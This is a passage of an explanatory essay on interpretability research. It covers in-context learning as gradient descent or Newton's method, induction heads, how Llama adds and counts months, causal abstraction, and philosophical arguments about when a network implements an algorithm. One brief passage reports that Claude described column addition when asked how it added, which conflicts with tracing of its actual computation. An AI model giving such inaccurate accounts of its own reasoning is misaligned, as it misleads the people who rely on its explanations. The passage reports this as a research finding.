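Here $X$ contains all the example inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a small number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose the variation, as measured by $XX^\top$, is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. With $\gamma = 0.5$, these become $1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.25$ and $0.1 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.09$, so the ratio falls from 10 to less than 3. This speeds up gradient descent, because when the ratio is large, a learning rate small enough for the first direction makes little progress in the second.

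To match the five-layer network, the researchers tuned a learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The fit was then almost perfect, but they had adjusted the algorithm to the network, and averaging the network's weights with the constructed ones now increased the error. Networks with standard softmax attention matched the construction less well than those with linear attention.

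### A faster method

Results from a larger network cast more doubt on plain gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with the GPT-2 design, which uses softmax attention, and argued that it used something closer to iterative Newton's method. The network had 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and its prompts contained up to 40 examples with 20 input numbers each.

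The best multipliers for a set of examples are $S^{-1}X^\top y$, where $S = X^\top X$ and the rows of $X$ are now the example inputs. The difficult part is inverting $S$, which is the matrix version of dividing by it. Iterative Newton's method improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse using only multiplication and subtraction:

$$M_{\text{new}} = 2M - MSM$$

If $S$ is just the number 4, the method has to find 0.25. Starting from an estimate of 0.1, it squares the relative error at every iteration:

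| Newton iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.2176 | 0.2458 | 0.2499 |
| Relative error | 60% | 36% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Gradient steps that give the same estimate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The last row assumes that gradient descent starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient descent also reaches every estimate in the table, but later. A network whose final answers match Newton's method will therefore also match gradient descent, if gradient descent runs for long enough. To tell the two methods apart, one has to measure how fast the network's estimates improve from layer to layer.

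Fu and colleagues trained a separate output step for each layer to get a prediction from each one. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer advanced the prediction by about three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the prediction grew exponentially with each layer, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. When the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, measured by variance, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the network still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on the easier data. The uneven directions changed from prompt to prompt, so the network could not have learned a single correction in advance.

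These results make plain gradient descent very unlikely as an account of this network, but the case for Newton's method is weaker. The separate output steps show what a researcher can predict from each layer, but the network may not use those predictions. The comparison also doesn't test whether swapping an internal estimate of the inverse between prompts changes the answer as Newton's method requires. Another fast method, BFGS, also kept pace with the layers. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximately implements some "second-order method", one that accounts for how the slope of the error changes.

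They also proved that a transformer could implement $k$ iterations of Newton's method with $k + 8$ layers. With that construction, a 12-layer network can perform four iterations, and 21 iterations would take 29 layers. The trained network performed like 21 iterations with only 12 layers, so it must do the calculation differently. The proof shows that a transformer could implement Newton's method, but it doesn't explain why the trained network behaves like Newton's method.

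The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that deeper networks correct for uneven directions, which plain gradient descent doesn't do. Fu and colleagues mention a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method and improve as quickly. So both groups can agree that these deeper networks improve their estimates in stages, and faster than plain gradient descent does. Whether to call the procedure gradient descent depends partly on how many modifications the name allows.

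### Pretrained language models

Researchers trained each of these networks on the task they tested it on. Language models learn to predict text, and their ability to learn from examples emerges as a by-product. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that results from networks trained directly on the task provide little evidence about language models.

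Researchers tested LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights released in 2023, on four text classification datasets. They either put up to eight labelled examples in the model's prompt or used the same examples to change its weights by gradient descent, then tested it without them. The two methods produced different accuracy and assigned the highest probabilities to different words. With gradient descent on eight examples, the model was right 36 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. It took 512 examples to raise this to between 65 and 75 percent, roughly what the model achieved with far fewer examples in its prompt.

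Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Order makes no difference in ordinary gradient descent, which averages the errors over all the examples before each step. When the researchers put eight news examples in ten different orders, LLaMA's predictions changed with the order, and they varied more than those of models trained by versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. This sensitivity to order rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and ordinary gradient descent.

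Their third objection was that the construction of von Oswald and colleagues requires some weight matrices to consist almost entirely of zeros. In a model with LLaMA's dimensions, more than 99.99 percent of the entries would be zero, but LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. This objection is less convincing because, as von Oswald and colleagues had noted, only certain products of their matrices matter, so matrices with few zeros could produce the same result.

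The comparison with fine-tuning also tests a stronger claim than the one about small networks. Shen and colleagues ran gradient descent on LLaMA's own weights for 200 passes through the examples, updating either all the weights or part of a single layer. In the construction, gradient descent improves a small model that exists only implicitly in the activations, possibly in just one step. LLaMA might do something like this in some of its heads and still differ from a fine-tuned model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible part of the network. Their evidence counts heavily against the general claim that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out that gradient descent plays a limited role.

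A 2025 result appears to rescue the general claim by proving an exact equivalence. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered an attention layer followed by a layer with weights $W$. Write $a$ for the attention layer's output when the prompt has no examples and $a'$ for its output when it does. Now change the weights by

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

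With the changed weights and no examples, the second layer receives $a$ and computes $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa'$, which is what the original weights compute with the examples present. If $W$ is 2, $a$ is 3 and $a'$ is 4, then $\Delta W$ is 2/3, and both calculations give 8. In a ten-layer transformer, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

The result is true of any such network, including one with random weights. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes to $W$ as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that one can do this for any sequence of changes. For example, with a learning rate of 1, moving a weight from 5 to 3 is a step that reduces the error $2w$, whose slope is 2. Moving it from 3 to 11 is then a step that reduces a different error, $-8w$. Because the measure of error can change at every step, calling the changes gradient descent doesn't rule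 out any sequence, just as Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted alignment maps allow any network to match any algorithm.

The changed weights also don't exist anywhere in the network. Dherin and colleagues call them implicit because they belong to a different calculation that would give the same output, and they present this as an "as if" claim. The implicit weights are also different for each new input, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all inputs. The study's experiment on a transformer trained for linear regression is more informative. The implicit changes pointed in nearly the same direction as real gradient steps on the same examples, and reduced the error similarly. This result was not guaranteed, so it is evidence that the trained network behaves like gradient descent on this task.

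### Copying with induction heads

If a text has mentioned "Marta Kowalczyk" and "Marta" appears again, "Kowalczyk" is a good guess for the next word. The simplest algorithm for making such guesses finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it.

A transformer can do this with two attention heads in different layers. The first, called a previous-token head, copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "Kowalczyk" also records that "Marta" came before. When "Marta" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, looks for a position whose recorded predecessor is "Marta", finds "Kowalczyk", and raises the probability of that word.

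In 2022, Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test this account on a two-layer, attention-only language model, focusing on words for which induction was likely to help. Causal scrubbing replaces activations in ways that shouldn't affect the model's performance if a hypothesis is right. The simple algorithm recovered only about 35 percent of the loss. A more permissive hypothesis, which let the induction heads use information from a few nearby positions and through more routes than the previous-token head, recovered about 89 percent.

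The low score shows that the induction heads depended on information the simple algorithm ignores, not that the model fails to copy. The refined hypothesis scored better, but it is less of an algorithm than the rule it replaced, because it specifies where the relevant information comes from without fully specifying what the heads do with it. The claim that these heads contribute to copying is well supported, but the simple copying algorithm is a poor description of what they do, even in this tiny model.

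Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be a special case of gradient descent, and their formula for linear attention shows how. Suppose each word is represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 in a place reserved for that word. Let $x$ be the current word, $x_i$ an earlier word and $y_i$ the word that followed it. The product $x_i \cdot x$ is then 1 if the earlier word is the same as the current one and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. This makes one step of gradient descent, on this representation, the same as the copying rule. For example, if "red" has come before "car" twice and "bus" once, then after another "red" the score for "car" is twice the score for "bus".

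The two descriptions imply different outputs when words have overlapping representations, as they do in real language models. A gradient step would also give some weight to words that followed "crimson", while strict copying would ignore them. Researchers could use such near-matches to test which description fits better.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on a regression task, giving it the inputs and outputs as separate items. It learned to do as well as one step of gradient descent, not two. Shortly before its performance improved, the first layer's output began to depend strongly on the neighbouring item. They took this as evidence that the first layer copies each output next to its input and the second performs the gradient step. If so, copying and gradient descent are successive parts of one process in this network.

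### Comparing numbers

The two-check account of Alpaca, a 2023 model, held up when Wu and colleagues changed the task. Without relearning the alignment, they put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". Interchange intervention accuracy was 0.83 in both cases, close to the original 0.86.

They also looked for an alignment in a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights. The best alignment scored 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 that a model would get by always giving the more common answer. When they changed the task, the score fell to zero, whereas Alpaca's barely changed.

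An algorithm with only the lower-limit check as an internal variable scored 0.90, better than the version with two checks. The results are compatible because the one-check version is a coarser description that includes the comparison with the upper limit in its final step, and aligning fewer variables leaves fewer ways to fail. Its score is also higher than Alpaca's own accuracy of 85 percent, which is possible because a swap can put the model in a better state than it reached by itself.

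Neither version describes how Alpaca compares two numbers. "Is 3.50 more than 1.30?" is a single step in the algorithm, but the network needs many operations to answer it. The boundary checks could accurately describe the network at their own level whether those operations resemble school arithmetic, rotations or a collection of special rules.

### Six months after August

Studies of addition have examined the computation inside such a step. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from 2024, questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 percent of the month questions, 92 percent of the weekday questions and 97 percent of the hour questions.

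Llama represents the months as points on a circle, so one might expect it to find the month six months after August by rotating six places, much as small networks do modular addition. It might instead treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. The two methods produce different intermediate values.

One month after February and seven months after August are both March, but the sums are different (2 + 1 = 3 and 8 + 7 = 15). If Llama rotates around a circle of twelve months, its internal result should be the same for both questions. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the layer 18 activations from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. Llama then output the sum from the month question in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It gave different numbers for sums like 3 and 15, and it never answered with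 a month.

Copying in the other direction also worked. When the researchers copied activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours, compared with about 8 percent by guessing for months and 14 percent for weekdays.

The circle of months was present in the activations at the word "August". But at the end of the question, where the model combines the two inputs, the researchers could not reliably find the circle until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition at layer 18. As in the digit network that Darade and Thorat studied, the activations contained a structure that suggested a plausible algorithm, but the network calculated its answer another way.

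The conflict between the two accounts is real, and the swaps favour addition followed by conversion, although many swaps failed. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February, and they studied only questions that count forwards, in a single model.

### Rules, rotations and digits

Feucht and colleagues call the shared method "base-10 addition", but it differs from the column addition that children learn. They trained simple formulas to read the sum from the activations as positions on circles, and succeeded for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The position on the period-10 circle gives the sum's last digit, and the position on the period-2 circle shows whether the sum is odd or even. For 18 + 4, the positions for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 are 0, 2, 2 and 2, which are the remainders when 22 is divided by each period.

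Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in layer 18's feedforward part, do most of that layer's computation for addition. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95 to 24 percent, but it fell only to 86 percent when they instead set all the others in that part to zero. The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period. Switching off just the two that track whether a sum is odd or even made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring number, such as 21 or 23 instead of 22.

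Earlier studies had given seemingly incompatible accounts of how language models add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights, including two from the Llama 3 family. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and promote the answers that fit it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm.

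In Llama, both descriptions may apply to the same mechanism. One neuron combines two signals. The first is strong when the hour in the question is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. This neuron alone follows the kind of rule that Nikankin and colleagues described. But each neuron with period 5 pushes the activations in a particular direction on the same circle, and their combined push points to the remainder of the sum, so as a group they behave like an addition of angles. Yip and colleagues found the same relation between single units and the whole layer in networks that learn modular addition.

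The accounts still differ on how unified the mechanism is. If the trigonometric account is right, the neurons should combine in a regular way for every pair of numbers, and a researcher who knew the rule could predict the result for an untested pair. A bag of heuristics could have gaps and exceptions wherever no neuron covers a pattern. The regular groups in Llama favour the trigonometric account for small sums, but the evidence is weaker for large ones. When only the 28 neurons were active, most of the remaining errors came from pairs of large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons with long periods. Steering the model to a different sum along the circles also required changes ten times the natural size, so something besides the circles may help determine the answer.

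*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives another account of addition. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

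This fits well with the circles in Llama, where period 10 gives the last digit and the longer periods give the approximate size. But the two models are different, so the similarity is only suggestive. The description in terms of two parallel routes is also coarser than the one in terms of six circles, and both could be true of a single model.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described column addition with a carried 1. This conflicts with the tracing, which showed a different process inside the model.

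## If several algorithms fit the same network, does it implement any of them?

Nikankin and colleagues found a collection of simple rules in language models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found the addition of angles. Both may accurately describe the same neurons in Llama, which would not be much of a problem. But if every algorithm for a task fitted every network that solves the task, saying that a network implements one of them would tell us nothing about how it works. Philosophers raised this worry about computation in general long before anyone applied it to trained networks.

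### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object carries out every program of a simple kind. A machine with two states, A and B, might go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its atoms keep moving and its surroundings keep affecting it. If its states in those seven minutes are $s_1$ to $s_7$, we can define "A" as being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$ and "B" as being in one of the others. The rock then goes through the same sequence as the machine. We can label its states in a similar way to match any other sequence. John Searle claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the program's structure.

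David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's translation covers only what the rock happened to do. A program also determines what would have happened otherwise. If the machine had been in B at the third minute, it would have been in A at the fourth, but nothing about the rock makes the corresponding statement true. Chalmers concluded that a translation must preserve causal structure, including what would happen under changes nobody makes.

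Chalmers found that even this was too weak for programs without inputs. Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it. The dial can record the program's starting state, and the clock can record how long it has run. Together they determine the program's current state, so a translation can match every combination of dial setting and clock reading to the correct state. Chalmers therefore also required a program's state to have several parts. Each must correspond to a separate part of the object and affect the others as the program specifies. Very few objects meet this condition for a complicated program. He accepted that one object can implement several programs at once and denied only that every object implements every program.

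Causal abstraction includes both of his requirements. It matches each variable of the algorithm to its own part of the network, and it uses interventions to test what would happen if those parts changed. This rules out Putnam's rock, but several recent results show that many algorithms can pass such tests on the same network.

### Two algorithms for exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are at least two ways to compute it:

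- an OR of two ANDs: ($a$ and not $b$) or ($b$ and not $a$)
- an AND of an OR and a NAND: ($a$ or $b$) and not ($a$ and $b$)

A single network can implement both. Suppose its first layer computes

$$p = \mathsf{ReLU}(a-b), \quad q = \mathsf{ReLU}(b-a), \quad m = \mathsf{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

and its second layer computes

$$s = p+q+m, \quad t = \mathsf{ReLU}(m-p-q)$$

The network answers 1 if $s - t$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

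| Input | $p$ | $q$ | $m$ | $s$ | $t$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first layer, $p$ and $q$ are the two ANDs. On the input (1, 1), replacing $p$ with its value on (1, 0) sets $s$ to 2 and $t$ to 0, so the answer changes from 0 to 1. The OR of two ANDs predicts this, because one of the ANDs is now true. In the second layer, the OR is true when $s$ is positive, and the NAND is true when $t$ is zero. On (1, 1), replacing $t$ with its value on (0, 1) makes $s-t$ equal to 1, so the answer again changes to 1, as the AND of an OR and a NAND predicts. All the other swaps also match the algorithms' predictions, so by Geiger and colleagues' definition, the network implements both algorithms exactly.

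The two descriptions are compatible because each short algorithm leaves out some steps of the same longer one. The longer algorithm computes the ANDs first, then the OR and the NAND from them, and then the answer.

If the second layer is instead $s = p+q+2m$ and $t = m$, and the network answers 1 when $s-2t$ is positive, the network gives the same answers as before, and each algorithm still passes every swap of its own variables. But on (1, 1), replacing $p$ with 1 raises $s$ to 3 and leaves $t$ at 1, so $s-2t$ is 1 and the network answers 1, as the OR of two ANDs predicts. The algorithm that combines an OR and a NAND predicts 0, because the OR is true and the NAND is false. The two algorithms therefore no longer fit together as parts of one account. Researchers can check whether two fitting algorithms are rivals by combining them into one model and testing interventions on all the variables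 together.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for multiple explanations in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or perfectly. They tested two candidate algorithms on it, checking every group of units that might hold an intermediate value. Both algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each with several different groups of units.

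They also searched without choosing an algorithm first. They listed the network's circuits (sub-networks that connect inputs to outputs) and kept those that compute exclusive-or by themselves. They found many, and a single circuit often had several consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, the two descriptions of the first exclusive-or network above are incompatible, although both are true and fit into one longer algorithm. An algorithm can also appear in two places because a network copies a value from one layer to the next. The searches therefore show that the usual tests don't select a single explanation, but they don't show how many of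 the explanations contradict one another.

### Maps that do the computing

The exclusive-or networks are tiny, and few algorithms compete to describe them. The theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues covers every algorithm for a task. It makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
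3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

If the alignment map can be any one-to-one function, the network then matches the algorithm exactly on all interchange interventions.

The proof builds a map that itself computes the algorithm's answer. Suppose a network always answers the price questions correctly, and the limits are 1.30 and 8.55. By the second assumption, the activations identify the prompt, so the map can represent each variable by a code for the whole prompt. A researcher takes the lower check from the run on 3.50 and the upper check from the run on 9.50. No prompt produces this combination of codes, so the map can translate it back into any activations that no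 prompt produces. The map can compute from the codes that the lower check is true and the upper check is false, so the algorithm's answer is "No". By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer "No", and the map translates the combination into those.

The swap succeeds even if the network contains no boundary check. Like Chalmers's dial and clock, the network only has to keep a record of the input, and the translation supplies the rest. Under these assumptions, "some one-to-one map aligns this network with column addition" is literally true of every network that adds correctly, but it adds nothing to the claim that the network gives the right answers.

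The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained small networks on the pair-comparison task, with each item represented by four numbers. With rotations as the maps, the networks matched the natural algorithm much less closely in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the comparisons had become harder to access there. A more flexible map gave an almost perfect match at every layer. Even in untrained networks, the most flexible maps scored above 80 percent.

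Another algorithm for the same task stores the first item instead of a comparison. Its score stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. When the researchers trained the flexible map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 percent on those examples. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55 percent, even on the training examples. They suspect the map was too small to represent the complicated function the proof describes.

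They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights, on sentences like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. The proposed algorithm records which name is repeated and outputs the other. The two smallest models never learned this task, but flexible maps could align them with the algorithm anyway. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, yet a flexible map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, when its weights were still random. Rotations came close to a perfect match only after full training.

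### Parasite features

Rotations and other linear maps are too simple to contain a whole algorithm, but they can still create a misleading match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) illustrates this with a false rule of English grammar that makes verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. The rule would require "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are".

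They imagine a language model that knows English grammar and add one neuron to it. The neuron's value is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. It has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect what the model writes.

Suppose the model also stores the subject's number as $n$, which is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and writes "are" when $n$ is positive. Let $g$ be the value of the added neuron. "The man" then gives $n=-1$ and $g=-1$, and "the woman" gives $n=-1$ and $g=1$. A linear map can define a coordinate that depends only on $g$ but changes both $g$ and $n$ when someone swaps it. The swap replaces the base sentence's $g$ with the source sentence's, and changes its $n$ to

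$$n_{\text{new}} = n_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(g_{\text{source}} - g_{\text{base}})$$

where the researcher chooses $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, swapping from "the woman" into "the man" gives $n = -1 + 2 = 1$, and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron is connected to nothing. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output, and only the map connects the two.

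They prove that some linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the two kinds of input are far enough apart compared with the variation within each kind. The variation matters because the map magnifies it too. If $g$ varied between −1.2 and −0.8 for masculine subjects, swapping one man for another would move $n$ by up to 0.4, which is too little to change the verb.

A rotation cannot magnify differences, and one that mixes the two directions equally moves $n$ by half the difference in $g$. In the example, $n$ rises only from −1 to 0. If the gender neuron's values were −3 and 3, $n$ would rise to 2 and the verb would change. So rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

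Real models have no added neuron, but they record the subject's gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for the false rule in Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a stretch of two coordinates. On new sentences, swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the verb that the false rule predicts, more consistently than with a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, the stretched map made the predicted verb about 17 times more likely relative to the other verb at the best layer, compared with about 8 times for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of about 12, which may mean that rotations find parasite features there without the stretch.

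No researcher would seriously propose that gender determines the verb. Their other main example is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99 percent of two-digit sums right, and one hypothesis is that it stores a carried 1, as in column addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect, but the stretched map could.

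Several checks suggest that this carry is a parasite feature. Sutter, Yao and colleagues set the two stretched coordinates to many different values and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by ten. By contrast, when they repeated the test on real agreement in number, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. They could also train the map so that swapping the carry changed the answer by any chosen amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy, even though no sensible method of addition has a carry worth, for example, 7.

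They then removed both coordinates, and accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. When they removed random pairs instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 percent. Llama seems to depend very little on these coordinates for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It might still store a carry elsewhere, in a form that linear maps can't isolate.

### Ruling out empty matches

Allowing only linear maps blocks the construction in the theorem. It also gave a more believable result for the Pythia models, where the rotations' success roughly followed the models' progress on the task. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot turn this into a principled argument for linear maps, and they cite growing evidence that networks store some information in ways these maps can't separate. The restriction can therefore hide a real variable, and it also lets parasite features through.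 Allowing only rotations excludes the carry in Llama but doesn't clearly exclude the gender rule in GPT-2 medium.

A researcher could also require that a swap leave the network in a state that some ordinary input produces. This excludes the maps in the proof, which send new combinations to activations that no input produces. It also excludes an illusion that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024, which depends on a direction that is inactive on ordinary inputs. But it doesn't exclude the false rule in the gender example, because the swap there gives $n=1$ and $g=1$, which is the model's normal state after "The women next to the counter".

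Requiring that the network itself use the proposed variable is more effective. Changing $g$ alone has no effect on the verb, and removing the supposed carry has almost none on Llama's sums. This is the best objection to both parasite features, and it applies even when every swap has the predicted effect. It isn't decisive, because networks can compensate and because Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't fully define when two directions work independently. They give only conditions they think are generally sufficient, such as the two directions having no effect on each other in the model's computation.

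Testing on new inputs helps rule out fits that come only from the flexibility of the map. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, a flexible map no longer fitted the untrained Pythia model with 410 million weights, but it still fitted the trained one perfectly.

Parasite features can pass this test because the directions they combine are real and stable. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues asked Llama for the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding." They trained a map to make the answer depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. With nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the predicted sentiment over the other by about 37 on average.

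Testing a false rule is a better control than testing a new set of words. If the same kind of map can also fit Llama to a false rule in which a carry is worth 7, then a good fit for a carry worth 10 is weak evidence that Llama does column addition. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison when they looked for the boundary checks in a model with random weights. If the false rules fit badly, a researcher has better reason to believe the plausible one, though the false rules may have failed only because they were easy to exclude.

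The most permissive response is to accept all the matches as implementations and ask which ones explain the network. Geiger and colleagues lean this way about their odd circuit for the pair-comparison task. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view on which explanations need not be unique as long as they help people predict or control a network. Control alone is too low a standard, because a researcher can control Llama's answers very well by swapping the supposed carry. Prediction is a better standard if it includes predicting the effects of damage, such as removing the supposed carry.

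### False claims and empty claims

The claim that some one-to-one map fits a network to column addition is true but uninformative. But it is false that a language model follows the gender rule, because without any intervention the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter", where the rule gives a different answer. The proof for linear maps doesn't change this. Swapping between two feminine subjects leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the match is exact only if the model already gives the algorithm's answers.

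The claim that Llama stores a carried 1 in the two stretched coordinates is harder to classify. It is at least approximately true under a definition that allows such maps and is based only on swaps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that passing swap tests is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description. Their view is closer to ordinary usage. Saying that a child carries the 1 means that the carry affects the child's answer during ordinary addition, not just that a teacher could use it to change the answer. The removal experiment suggests that the claim about Llama, read this way, is false.

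The fact that several algorithms fit a network is not in itself a reason to deny that it implements any of them. It does refute the stronger claim that the network implements one algorithm and no other. The claim that Alpaca makes two boundary checks could still be true if another algorithm were found to fit equally well. But if the two algorithms predicted different answers after the same intervention, Alpaca's answer could match at most one of the predictions.

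## When a network makes errors, is it running the algorithm badly or running a different one?

If an algorithm fits a network nearly perfectly, writing the network's errors into the algorithm always produces one that fits better. Alpaca, for example, gets about 15 percent of the price questions wrong, and we can describe it as running the two-check algorithm badly or running some messier algorithm well.

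### The amended algorithm

Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares two pairs but treats one pair of different items as identical. If $M$ is the natural algorithm and $M^*$ is the version with this exception built in, then by their strict definition the network implements $M^*$ and not $M$.

They also give two reasons why someone might still prefer $M$. First, $M$ is simpler, and researchers who look for simple algorithms may make better predictions in general. Second, if a larger system treats the network's wrong answer as an error and corrects it, the network may be moving towards $M$ as an ideal.

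Choosing $M^*$ also raises a problem about representation. By the criteria that Geiger and colleagues use, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. According to $M$, the state for identical items misrepresents the odd pair, which helps explain the wrong answer. According to $M^*$, the same state stands for "identical, or else that odd pair", which is true of the odd pair. Someone who always amends the algorithm in this way will never find a state that misrepresents anything, and on many accounts a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it.

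Two examples help to test the possible answers. In both, $M$ is addition. The first is a pocket calculator that has room for eight digits and drops the leading digit of a nine-digit sum, so it shows 10,000,000 for 60,000,000 + 50,000,000. Its $M^*$ is addition modulo 100,000,000, which it does perfectly. The second is the digit network described earlier, which answers 15 whenever the sum is 16 or more. Its $M^*$ is addition with a ceiling of 15.

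### Kripke's machine

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the same problem about machines in general. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs his argument from the transcript of a 1984 lecture. Kripke was arguing against the view that mental states are like the states of a program, so he asked what makes it true that a machine is running one program and not another.

A machine doesn't have to give the right product for every pair of numbers to count as a multiplier, since every real machine has limited memory and eventually breaks down. We can define "nultiplication" as an operation that gives the product of two numbers if both are below some enormous limit, and zero otherwise. If the limit is high enough, multiplication and nultiplication agree on every problem anyone will ever give the machine.

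Kripke argued that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program, so malfunctioning isn't a physical property of the machine. Answering zero above the limit is a malfunction relative to multiplication but correct relative to nultiplication. We therefore can't establish that the machine multiplies by saying that it *would* give the product if it didn't malfunction. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that a machine with a stuck gear could be doing exactly what it should, relative to a sufficiently eccentric program. Burgess notes that whether a machine malfunctions also depends on how one reads it as an implementation of the program. For a neural network, the alignment map provides that reading.

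People rarely notice the problem because they know that engineers design machines for a purpose. Kripke asked them to consider a machine that "just fell from the sky". In response, *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of physical computation can avoid his criticism without becoming circular.

An engineer who opens the calculator can see from its wiring that it drops the ninth digit, and so can predict every answer, including 10,000,000. But two engineers who agree about all the wiring could still disagree about whether the calculator adds badly or does modular addition well.

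Neural networks are in one way a harder case than worn machines. A worn gear no longer does what it did when it was new, but a network with fixed weights produces its wrong answers by the same calculation as its right ones. The exception is when a faulty chip corrupts a number while running the network and so departs from the calculation the weights specify, but Alpaca's wrong answers follow from its weights.

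### Competence and performance

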